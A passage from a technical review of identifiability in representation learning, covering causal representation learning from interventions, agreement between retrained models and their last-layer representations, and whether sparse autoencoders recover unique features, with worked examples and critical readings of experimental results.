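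which depends only on the factor and its direct causes. The nonlinear theorems differ mainly in what they add to extract z_i from this.

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the factors are Gaussian with linear mechanisms. The difference is then a quadratic function of the factors, again with rank one if the factor has no causes. According to Moran and Aragam, this structure is enough to identify f up to a linear map, and the linear argument then applies.

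Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, make no such assumption about the mechanisms but require two different hard interventions on each factor. The difference in log-density between the two resulting environments is log q(z_i) − log q′(z_i), where q and q′ are the distributions that the interventions impose. This difference depends only on z_i because a hard intervention removes the influence of the factor's causes. The user must know which two environments intervene on the same factor. Varici and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*.

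*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja et al., 2023) restricts the mixing function to polynomials, which under certain conditions reduces the problem to the linear case. If an intervention then holds a factor constant, that factor can be identified as the direction in which the data stop varying.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) studied soft interventions in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*. For nonlinear mixing, they still needed to know which environments act on the same factor. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, dropped that requirement and allowed several factors to change at once.

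| Result | Mixing function | Mechanisms | Environments besides the baseline | What is identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One hard intervention per factor | Factors and graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | May be nonlinear | One intervention per factor that fixes it at a constant | Factors and graph |
| Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues | Injective, differentiable | Linear, Gaussian noise | One hard intervention per factor | Factors and graph |
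| Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) | General | General | Two hard interventions per factor, known pairs | Factors and graph |
| Varici and colleagues | General | General | Two hard interventions per factor, unknown pairs | Factors and graph |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | General | General | Soft interventions on single factors, known grouping | Graph; factors up to surrounding parents |
| Ng and colleagues | General | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Many, hard or soft, on any number of factors | Graph; factors up to surrounding parents |

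A surrounding parent of a factor is a direct cause of it that is also a direct cause of everything the factor influences. Suppose that altitude affects temperature and temperature affects snow depth, but altitude has no direct effect on snow depth. Altitude is therefore not a surrounding parent of temperature. If a model replaced temperature with a mixture of temperature and altitude, its causal graph would need an extra arrow from altitude to snow depth to undo the mixing, and a learning method that selects for fewer arrows would exclude it. Snow depth influences nothing, so mixing it with temperature requires no extra arrow and remains possible. In a simulation of such a chain, Ng and colleagues recovered the first two factors without mixing, but the third remained mixed with the second.

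Placing fewer restrictions on the interventions requires more environments. The formula of Ng and colleagues gives a minimum of 14 environments for a chain of three factors and 56 for a chain of ten. Their theorem also excludes mechanisms that are linear in every environment, because it relies on third derivatives of the log-density, which are zero for linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise.

### Sparse mechanism shifts

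The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that when conditions change, only a few mechanisms change with them. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle et al., 2022) uses this hypothesis to prove identifiability. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (Lopez, Tagasovska et al., 2022) applies a version of it to cells. In that version, the graph connects interventions to the factors they affect, and the factors themselves are independent within each environment.

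Sparsity helps when only the means of Gaussian factors change, a case in which the identifiable VAE fails. Suppose one drug raises the mean of the first factor by 1 and a second drug raises the mean of the second factor by 1. After a 45-degree rotation of the factors, each drug shifts both means by 0.71. The rotated model fits equally well but has four shifts instead of two, so a penalty on the number of shifts selects the true factors.

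The same penalty can select the wrong factors if the true shifts are not sparse. If the first drug raised both means, and the second raised one and lowered the other by the same amount, the rotated factors would need fewer shifts than the true ones.

Lopez and colleagues adapted Lachapelle's model, the sparse VAE, to counts of RNA molecules. In their version, sVAE+, each perturbation has its own probability of affecting each factor, and the prior favours small probabilities. They simulated data with 15 factors, 100 perturbations and 500 cells per perturbation, and chose settings using UDR, the score based on agreement between training runs.

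The identifiable VAE reached an R² of 0.85 but an MCC of only 0.47, no better than an ordinary VAE. The theory predicts this for a model in which only the means change. The sparse VAE raised the MCC to 0.72 (standard deviation 0.14 over five runs), and sVAE+ raised it further.

### Invariance as a common principle

The proofs that use pairs of images, class labels or interventions have a similar structure. In each, some part of the generating process stays the same across data sets, and the learner must find a representation in which that part also stays the same. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) argues that many methods in the field can be understood this way, and that the invariances they use need not be causal.

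Two photographs of one person in different light share the values of certain factors. Two hard interventions on temperature leave unchanged the joint distribution of all factors that temperature does not influence, and the mechanisms of the factors it does influence. In the linear case, every term of Θ except one stays the same.

The invariance view also explains why a method can recover factors without causal assumptions about them. For example, it can use photographs that differ only in lighting to separate lighting from identity, whether or not the two are causally related. Determining which factor causes another, however, requires knowing that the change between environments was a change to a causal mechanism.

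A model must limit what may change as well as state what stays the same. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, makes this point about both the mechanisms and the mixing function. It describes a theorem for linear Gaussian factors whose causal coefficients vary with the context. The theorem requires enough variation and a reference condition in which the factors do not influence each other.

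### When nobody can change one factor at a time

Experimenters can rarely act on exactly one hidden factor, yet the theorems with the strongest guarantees require this. Ng and colleagues point out that common genetic techniques such as RNA interference weaken a gene's activity without cutting it off from its regulators, so they are soft interventions. Real changes of environment often alter several mechanisms together. Experimenters also can't easily know which factor they have changed when they have not yet identified the factors. Ng and colleagues prove that, for interventions on single factors, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling. Assuming known pairs of interventions on the same target is therefore a stronger requirement than it may seem.

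Squires and colleagues reply that some interventions may be selective enough. Their example is a library of small molecules, from which a researcher could keep only those that act on a single process in the cell. The rank argument offers a partial check, because a difference with rank above two shows that an intervention changed more than one factor. With 2,500 samples, a simple version of this test distinguished interventions on one factor from those on two much better than chance. But a low rank does not prove selectivity, because an intervention on two factors also gives a rank of two if no factor influences any other.

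Another answer is to weaken the requirement, as Ng and colleagues do. Their conditions allow unknown, soft and simultaneous changes, so non-experimental data can also be used. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* gives the example of New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage when neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Economists compared employment in the two states as if they were treatment and control groups. But dozens of environments that differ in enough ways may not occur naturally.

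Some methods need no interventions because they assume that each factor affects only some of the observed variables. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, consider two groups of observed variables, a and b, that are related only through k hidden factors, z. They prove that the matrix of mixed derivatives ∂² log p(a, b)/∂a∂b has rank k if the derivatives of log p(a|z) and log p(b|z) are linear in z, apart from a constant, and no direction is degenerate. The linearity assumption holds approximately when the noise is low or the nonlinearity is moderate.

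Li and colleagues compare groups in this way to find which observed variables share a hidden factor, and then recover the graph except for the direction of some arrows. Their algorithm requires each observed variable to measure a single factor. That may be reasonable for economic indicators, but a pixel typically depends on many factors.

For discrete factors, Moran and Aragam describe a weaker condition: for any two factors, each must affect at least one variable that the other does not. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) also uses such a condition to prove identifiability from observational data alone.

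### Where the theory stands

Moran and Aragam's review shows how far theorists have relaxed the early assumptions. For example, Jiang and Aragam proved that interventions can identify most of the graph without any restriction on the form of the mechanisms or the mixing function. They also showed that dropping any one of their assumptions allows a counterexample. But recovering the factors themselves is harder without restrictions on the functions, so the general theorems in the table require two hard interventions per factor.

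*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), for example, proves that the factors can be identified up to surrounding parents when there are at least as many environments as factors. Like almost all these results, the theorem assumes unlimited data. More recent papers, such as *Beyond identifiability* (2026), address finite samples and small numbers of environments.

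Moran and Aragam also warn that a factor can be identifiable without being meaningful. Principal component analysis, for example, returns well-defined directions that often have no clear interpretation. Some hidden factors in a data set will be artefacts, such as differences between laboratory batches, and the review lists how to handle them as an open question. Because the mathematics does not define "meaningful", researchers usually add labels or other annotations to obtain factors that match human concepts.

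### Tests on real systems

Most papers in the field test a method on artificial data generated to satisfy its assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a physical device instead. A light source shines through two rotating polarisers onto a camera. The factors are the light's red, green and blue levels and the two polariser angles. A computer sets all five, so their true values are known. Other sensors measure the light intensity, the angles and the current.

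The device tests only the assumptions about mixing, because the researchers drew the factor values from their own causal model, which they matched to each method's requirements. They also built a noise-free simulator of the device to see whether failures came from the real measurements. The photographs did contain enough information to recover all five factors, since a network trained with labels could do so.

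The method of Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues received 60,000 images, 10,000 from each of six environments. On simulated images it reached an MCC of 0.89, and its graph differed from the true one by two arrows. On real images the MCC was 0.29, the graph had 7.6 errors on average, and five random starts produced very different graphs. For comparison, a coordinate that mixed five independent factors equally would have a correlation of 0.45 with each. The learned coordinates therefore contained little information about the factors, at least in linear form.

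Gamella and colleagues attribute this failure to non-additive noise in the real images. The method assumes a deterministic mixing function, and noise can obscure the small changes in the distribution of hidden factors that it has to detect.

The other two methods failed for less obvious reasons. One uses several views of the same scene, such as a photograph and a sensor reading, and should recover the factors the views share. It recovered the colours from the photographs and light sensors but not the polariser angles, even though one of the views was an almost direct reading of the angle. The part of the network that processed the photographs had not learned to represent the angles. A photograph's brightness depends on the difference between the two angles, and only reflections at the edge of the image reveal each angle separately.

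The third method, CITRIS, uses time series in which the learner knows which factor each intervention targeted. The average R² between the learned coordinates and their matching factors was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on the simulator. Since CITRIS failed on both, noise cannot be the main explanation. Gamella and colleagues left out a selection step used in the original work because it requires the true factors, which a user would not have. They could not rule out that a different network or more data would have helped.

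A failure on such a simple device is more informative than a success would be. It shows that a method can miss the factors because its assumptions are slightly wrong or because training does not find the optimum, but it does not refute the theorems. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the field needs reliable implementations as much as weaker assumptions. They had trouble finding public, tested code, which limited their choice of methods.

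Single-cell biology offers many real interventions, but the true factors are unknown. Lopez and colleagues trained their models on about 105,000 leukaemia cells, most of which had undergone one of 212 genetic perturbations, and held out the 30 perturbations with the strongest effects. For the held-out perturbations, they then fitted only the factor distributions and measured how well each model predicted the cells. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 775.3 for sVAE+, 776.0 for the sparse VAE, 776.3 for the ordinary VAE and 777.9 for the identifiable VAE.

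These differences are several times larger than the variation between runs, but the gap between sVAE+ and the ordinary VAE is only about 0.1% of the score. On a second data set, with 683 perturbations, sVAE+ also did best for most of the eight biological pathways that the researchers held out one at a time.

The learned effects were also less sparse than expected under the hypothesis, with several factors responding to each perturbation. Lopez and colleagues note that experimenters often measure cells hours or days after the intervention, when feedback has spread its effects to other processes. A change to one mechanism then shifts many factors, just as moving a hut uphill also changes its temperature. In a model without causal arrows between the factors, each of these consequences counts as a separate shift.

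Squires and colleagues applied their linear method to lung cancer cells with 83 different mutations of the gene KRAS. Mutations at two positions already known to drive cancer acted on factors that affected many other factors. Five of the factors were associated with patients' survival in a separate data set, at a significance level of 0.1 after correction for multiple tests. The analysis assigned each mutation its own factor, although several mutations may well act on the same process. Squires and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

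## Whether retraining gives the same representation

Researchers rarely know the true factors behind real data such as cell images, so they cannot check directly whether a model has found them, but they can retrain the model and see whether the new representation matches the old one. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, call a representation statistically identifiable if independent training runs produce matching representations, and structurally identifiable if those representations match the factors that generated the data.

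### Two definitions with an error tolerance

Both definitions allow for a class H of harmless maps, such as rotations, and for an error ε. Let r and r′ be any two encoders that minimise the expected training loss. The representation is statistically identifiable up to H, within ε, if for every such pair some h in H satisfies

‖r(x) − h(r′(x))‖ ≤ ε for almost every x.

Now let z(x) be the factor values most likely to have produced x. Structural identifiability requires that for every such encoder r, some h in H satisfies

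‖h(r(x)) − z(x)‖ ≤ ε for almost every x.

The tolerance ε measures the worst case, so it is large if two runs disagree badly on even one kind of input. Both definitions consider only encoders that reach the minimum of the loss on unlimited data, so ε does not account for incomplete training.

If every run lies within δ of the true factors after a rotation, any two runs lie within 2δ of each other after a rotation. But runs can agree with each other without matching the true factors, so a high UDR score does not prove disentanglement. For example, suppose standardized height and foot length have a correlation of 0.9. Principal component analysis, which finds the uncorrelated directions in which data vary most, returns their rescaled sum (variance 1.9) and difference (variance 0.1). With enough data, every run gives these same two coordinates, apart from their signs, even though each coordinate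 mixes height and foot length.

The usual definition of identifiability for generative models also compares two models. It guarantees recovery only if the true process belongs to the same family, because the process can then be one of the two models. Nelson and colleagues read Comon's theorem on linear ICA as a result about agreement between models that implies recovery when the data are a linear mixture of independent factors.

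### Equal predictions and the last layer

For classifiers and language models, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved statistical identifiability without assuming anything about hidden factors. Their theorem covers models whose output probabilities have the form

p(y|x) = exp(w_y·r(x)) / Σ_k exp(w_k·r(x)).

Here r(x) is the representation in the last layer, with M coordinates, and w_y is a learned vector for label y. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far and the labels are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

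Suppose a second model, with r′ and w′, gives the same probabilities for every input. Taking the difference between the log-probabilities of two labels a and b removes the sum in the denominator:

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = (w_a − w_b)·r(x).

The left side is the same for both models, so

(w_a − w_b)·r(x) = (w′_a − w′_b)·r′(x).

Now choose M pairs of labels, and let the differences between their vectors be the columns of two matrices, W and W′. Then Wᵀr(x) = W′ᵀr′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

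r(x) = (Wᵀ)⁻¹W′ᵀ r′(x).

The matrix on the right does not depend on x, so each representation is an invertible linear map of the other.

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that the matrices be invertible the diversity condition. A representation with M coordinates needs at least M + 1 labels to meet it. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens as labels, which is more than enough. A classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates in its last layer cannot meet the condition.

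Two representations that match up to a linear map can still have quite different coordinates. Suppose there are three labels and two coordinates, and the first model's label vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its coordinates are then the log-odds of the second and third labels against the first. If the other model's label vectors are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), its coordinates are half the sum and half the difference of those log-odds. An input with log-odds of 2 and 0 is represented as (2, 0) in the first model and (1, 1) in the other.

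To measure agreement, Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two representations as correlated as possible. An average correlation of 1 means the representations are linear maps of each other. In a simulation with 18 classes and two coordinates, the average rose to its maximum during training. On small photographs, agreement between pairs of self-supervised networks increased with the amount of data and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

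They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Correlations between the models were much stronger at the last layer than at three earlier layers, as the theory would suggest. However, the theorem does not strictly apply here, because the models have different widths and do not make identical predictions.

### Models of different width

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed both the equal-width requirement and the diversity condition. A model's predictions depend only on the dot products of r(x) with differences between label vectors. Any part of r(x) perpendicular to all these differences has no effect on the output, so training on predictions alone does not determine it. Label vectors can also contain parts that have no effect, because those parts are perpendicular to r(x) for every input.

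Marconato and colleagues define a model's effective complexity as the number of directions that remain after discarding the ineffective parts on both sides. They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when they have the same effective complexity and their remaining parts are related by invertible linear maps that together preserve the products. A model with 768 coordinates can therefore be equivalent to one with 1,600. The discarded parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

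This result helps explain which regularities all equivalent models share. In many language models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the effective directions, these differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context. Every model with the same predictions must therefore also have parallel differences there.

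The main theorem concerns a property called relational linearity. Suppose a model reads a text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" The property holds if, at least in the directions that matter for the answer, the representation of the text and question together is a linear function of the representation of the text alone, plus a constant. A linear classifier applied to the text's representation can then predict the model's answer. If all the relevant directions are effective, then either every model with the same predictions has this property or none does.

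The theorem doesn't determine which properties will appear. It also doesn't explain why researchers often find parallel vectors when they plot the main directions of variation of the full representation. That representation includes parts that have no effect on predictions, and large distortions in those parts would hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues conclude that either the trained models happen to meet the diversity condition or some inductive bias keeps the distortions small.

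Even two well-trained models may not make the same predictions. A representation of fixed width may be unable to express the true distribution of text, and softmax gives every sequence a positive probability, although some never occur. The comparison also requires both models to use the same tokens.

### When predictions are only nearly equal

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions while no linear map connects their representations. Their construction has three steps:

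1. Take a model in which the representation of each input points most nearly towards the vector of one label, and all label vectors have the same length ρ.
2. Build a second model by exchanging the directions of some labels. Move each input's representation along with its label, keeping the angle between them the same.
3. Increase ρ in both models without changing the representations.

As ρ grows, both models give almost all the probability to the same label, so their predictions become nearly identical. But the clusters of inputs are still arranged differently in the two models.

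The divergence barely reflects this difference because it weights each label's difference in log-probability by the label's probability. Suppose one model gives "chair" a probability of one in a million for a picture of a cat, and the other gives it one in a billion. The log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but this adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence. The linear map in Roeder's proof depends on log-probabilities, including those of very unlikely labels.

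In a numerical version of the construction, Nielsen and colleagues increased ρ from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001. A low training loss does not guarantee similar representations either, because both models can come arbitrarily close to the minimum cross-entropy loss if each input has only one label.

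Nielsen and colleagues then define a stricter distance, which compares rescaled log-probabilities and gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates and a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity. The bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25 for two coordinates, or below 0.00065 for 768. Nielsen and colleagues say that the bound is not tight, so real models may agree more closely than it guarantees.

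Another experiment used image classifiers with two-coordinate representations, trained on ten classes. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two models had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the average canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their predictions also differed, with a divergence of about 1.1, so the experiment shows that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal predictions can.

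Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths from 16 to 256 on artificial classification tasks. Greater width seemed to make the networks' representations more similar, as well as their predictions under the stricter distance. The theorem does not imply this, so it probably reflects an inductive bias of wide networks.

### Extending the result to earlier layers

All these theorems concern the last layer, which determines the log-odds linearly. Nelson and colleagues consider representations that pass through a nonlinear function g before they reach the output, such as the decoder of an autoencoder. Their theorem requires four things:

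- All optimal runs produce the same output for each input.
- The function g is smooth and never gives the same output for two different representations.
- It changes the distance between nearby points by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L.
- The representations fill a convex region, which has no holes or dents.

The representations of any two runs then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, within

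ε = c√(2L + L²) · Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two representations and c depends only on the number of coordinates.

The proof maps a point in the first run's representation through that run's decoder and then through the inverse of the second run's decoder. Since the two runs' outputs are equal, the result is the second run's representation of the same input. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the two steps together change them by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². By a theorem from geometry, a map that changes distances this little is close to one that preserves them exactly. When L = 0, the argument is the same as for mixing functions that are local isometries.

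The numerical guarantee is very weak. For three coordinates, c is about 18.8, so ε exceeds Δ unless L is below about 0.0014. A decoder that stretches some distances by 1% is over this limit. The theorem is more useful for predicting that runs will agree better when the decoder distorts distances less.

Squared-error autoencoders meet the first requirement if they are flexible enough, because the best possible output is unique. Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to the earlier layers of classifiers and language models by treating the last layer as the output. But the new proof needs equal outputs, and Roeder's theorem determines the last layer only up to a linear map, which may stretch one direction ten times as much as another. The convexity requirement is also doubtful for classifiers, because their representations often form separate clusters. Two runs could arrange these clusters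 differently without distorting any short distances, as Nielsen's image classifiers did.

Nelson and colleagues remove the remaining rotation by applying whitening and linear ICA to the representation after training. They prove that small differences between runs stay small, so the runs agree up to the order and sign of their coordinates. The method requires the least Gaussian directions to be clearly defined, but the coordinates do not have to be independent.

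### How closely trained models agree

Nelson and colleagues first tested the role of distortion with pairs of small autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. They varied how far the decoder departed from a linear function, since a decoder closer to linear can distort distances less. Pairs with less distortion agreed better, even though none reconstructed the images perfectly. At one extreme the network was entirely linear, and good agreement is expected there because such a network essentially performs principal component analysis.

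They then compared pairs of pretrained models. The table gives the average distance between matching representations after each kind of alignment, as a fraction of Δ:

| Pair of models | Reordering and sign flips | ICA, then reordering | Best rotation and scaling | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
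| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

A masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct images with missing patches. ICA uses no information about how the two models correspond, but it achieved 59% of the best rotation's improvement over reordering alone for the first pair of masked autoencoders, and 25% for the language models.

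The figures support linear alignment of the language models less clearly than Nelson and colleagues suggest when they call it excellent. Theory predicts agreement up to a linear map for language models and up to a rotation for autoencoders, but allowing a general linear map instead of a rotation improved the alignment only slightly for the language models and a great deal for the autoencoders. An error of 0.131 may also be large in practice, because Δ is the distance between the two most extreme representations, and most pairs are closer together. For the language models and classifiers, the comparison used only the last layer, so it did not test the extension to earlier layers.

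### When agreement implies recovery

If the data-generating process meets the same conditions as the decoder, separate training runs recover the true factors as well as agreeing with each other. Nelson and colleagues assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the mixing function barely distorts distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Their proof can then treat the inverse of the true mixing function as one run's encoder. Any trained encoder must match this inverse up to a rotation, which ICA removes, again within some error.

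A white square that can move and grow illustrates the assumption about distances. In suitable units, moving and growing change the image at equal rates and in perpendicular directions, but both rates increase with the square root of the square's width. If the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest, distances stretch twice as much among the large squares as among the small ones. Even this simple scene is far outside the range where the bound is informative. In real photographs, objects also hide one another, so the image may not determine all the factors.

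A successful autoencoder can provide some evidence for the assumption. If its decoder barely distorts distances and its reconstructions are nearly perfect, the data have at least one description that nearly preserves distances. But the factors that produced the data may be different. If a program placed a ball on a field using polar coordinates, an autoencoder would tend to find something like Cartesian coordinates, because only those preserve distances.

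On artificial benchmarks with known, independent factors, the method often worked well. The scores below measure modularity (one factor per coordinate):

| Data set | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | β-VAE | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

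ICA greatly improved the ordinary autoencoder on the three rendered data sets but hardly at all on MPI3D, the only one made of photographs. QLAE, an autoencoder with discrete coordinates, scored higher on all four, although Nelson and colleagues call their ICA results state of the art. They also used the true factors to choose settings, which someone without labels could not do. On Isaac3D, the standard error over three runs was 0.17, much larger than ICA's lead over β-VAE.

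For a test on real data, Nelson and colleagues used OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Such images vary with the biology of the cells but also with the plate (the tray on which the cells grew) and other technical conditions. A classifier had to tell cells with a disabled gene from untreated ones on plates it had not seen in training. Its accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), depended on how they had processed the representation:

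| Gene | Unprocessed | Whitened | Whitened, random rotation | Whitened, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

ICA gave the best result for all six genes tested, improving on whitening alone by 0.004 to 0.025. The random rotation is a control because it contains the same information as the ICA representation. The difference between their results must therefore come from the choice of axes, which matters to the classifier because its decision trees examine one coordinate at a time.

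ICA also concentrated the information about the disabled genes in fewer coordinates. Nelson and colleagues interpret this as ICA separating biological from technical variation. The gain on unseen plates supports that interpretation, but nobody knows the true biological factors, so the experiment cannot confirm that any coordinate matches one. Their recovery theorem doesn't cover OpenPhenom, because a masked autoencoder cannot reconstruct hidden patches perfectly.

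### Whether large models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader claim that different large models are converging on a shared representation of the world. The theorems on retraining do not explain such a trend, because they compare models with the same outputs, whereas an image model and a language model predict different things. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that existing theory largely fails to explain agreement between different kinds of model.

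The experiments support a narrower version of the claim. Within one type of model, agreement between representations increased with more data in Roeder's tests and with greater width in both Roeder's and Nielsen's. Better performance alone cannot explain this, since Nielsen's construction gives two nearly perfect classifiers with unrelated representations. If larger models do converge, something about their architecture, training or data must also favour one solution. Convergence is incomplete even in an easy case. In the later Pythia comparison, two language models with the same architecture and training data still differed noticeably after the best linear alignment.

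Even if every model learned the same representation, we would still not know which factors it captured. Models trained on the same microscope images could all learn to represent differences between plates, which account for real variation in the pixels but which biologists want to remove.

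## Whether sparse autoencoders recover unique features

Linear ICA finds at most as many coordinates as a representation has dimensions, but a language model may represent far more properties of a text than that. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns more directions than the representation has dimensions and relies on sparsity to tell them apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

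Let x be a network's activations at one layer, a list of N numbers. An SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + … + z_K d_K,

where b is a fixed offset, each atom d_i is a direction of length 1, and K is larger than N. An encoder computes the code z, usually with one matrix multiplication followed by a step that sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce the squared reconstruction error. A ReLU SAE also has an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and simply keeps the k largest coefficients.

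The method assumes that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model predicting the word "burglary" in a sentence. The activations just before that word might be a multiple of a "muddy footprint" direction plus a multiple of a "broken window" direction. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions in this way, provided that only a few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

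### Several codes for one activation

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three atoms: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. Three different pairs of atoms produce the vector (2, 1):

| Code | Sum of the two parts | Total of the absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ + d₂ | (2, 0) + (0, 1) | 3 |
| d₁ + √2 d₃ | (1, 0) + (1, 1) | 2.41 |
| 2√2 d₃ − d₂ | (2, 2) − (0, 1) | 3.83 |

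Most SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, which excludes the third code. An L1 penalty would favour the second. A TopK objective scores the first two equally, because both use two atoms and reconstruct the vector perfectly, even though one uses features 1 and 2 and the other uses features 1 and 3.

Signal-processing researchers found conditions on the dictionary that prevent this. One condition limits the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. If two different codes with k atoms each gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. That cannot happen if (2k − 1)μ < 1, because the atom with the largest coefficient then overlaps too little with the others for them to cancel it. In the example μ is 0.71, so the condition guarantees unique codes only for k = 1.

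A realistic SAE cannot meet the low-coherence condition. A typical small one has 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. Any set of 4,096 directions in that space includes a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.033, so the condition can hold for at most 15 active atoms.

The restricted isometry property is less demanding. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

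for every code z with at most 2k active atoms, where D is the matrix of atoms and δ is below 1. The difference between two codes is such a z, so unless it is zero, the two codes produce different vectors. A small error in x also leads to only a small error in the code. The drawback is that nobody can check the property directly for a large dictionary. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms to examine.

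### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Both conditions concern codes for a known dictionary, but an SAE has to learn its dictionary. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem that covers the dictionary and the codes together. The theorem assumes that no two different codes with k atoms give the same vector, which the paper calls the spark condition. A finite set of codes can then be chosen so that, if two dictionaries satisfy the condition and both reconstruct the resulting vectors exactly with k atoms per vector, the dictionaries and the codes are the same up to order and scale.

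The set contains k·C(K, k)² codes, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from K. This is 940,800 codes for 16 atoms and k = 3, and more than 10¹⁹⁴ for 4,096 atoms and k = 40.

Fewer examples can be enough in practice. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 vectors from 16 true features in eight dimensions and trained SAEs with the correct number of atoms. After one-to-one matching, the average absolute cosine between learned atoms and true features was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard ones. They argue that TopK training favours the theorem's conditions. But SAEs trained on real activations never reconstruct them exactly, so the theorem as stated does not apply to them.

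Agreement on the dictionary does not imply agreement on the codes, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved with an explicit dictionary. It contains k perpendicular atoms, plus two more in the plane of the last two:

(1, κ)/√(1 + κ²) and (κ, 1)/√(1 + κ²), with κ between 0 and 1.

Any further atoms lie in the space that the first k atoms span. Each vector in the plane can be written as a combination of either the two original atoms or the two new ones. With κ = 0.5, for instance, the vector (1, 1) has coefficients of 1 and 1 on the original pair, or 0.75 and 0.75 on the new pair. So for any continuous encoder that uses at most k atoms, there is another with exactly the same reconstructions but different active atoms on some inputs, provided the reconstructions sometimes have a component in the plane.

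The paper's theorem proves only that codes can differ for one unusually bad dictionary, whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional space. It does not support the abstract's claim that training runs are likely to give different dictionaries and codes. Experiments are needed to measure how much SAEs differ in practice.

### How much changes with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so the SAEs differed only in their starting weights.

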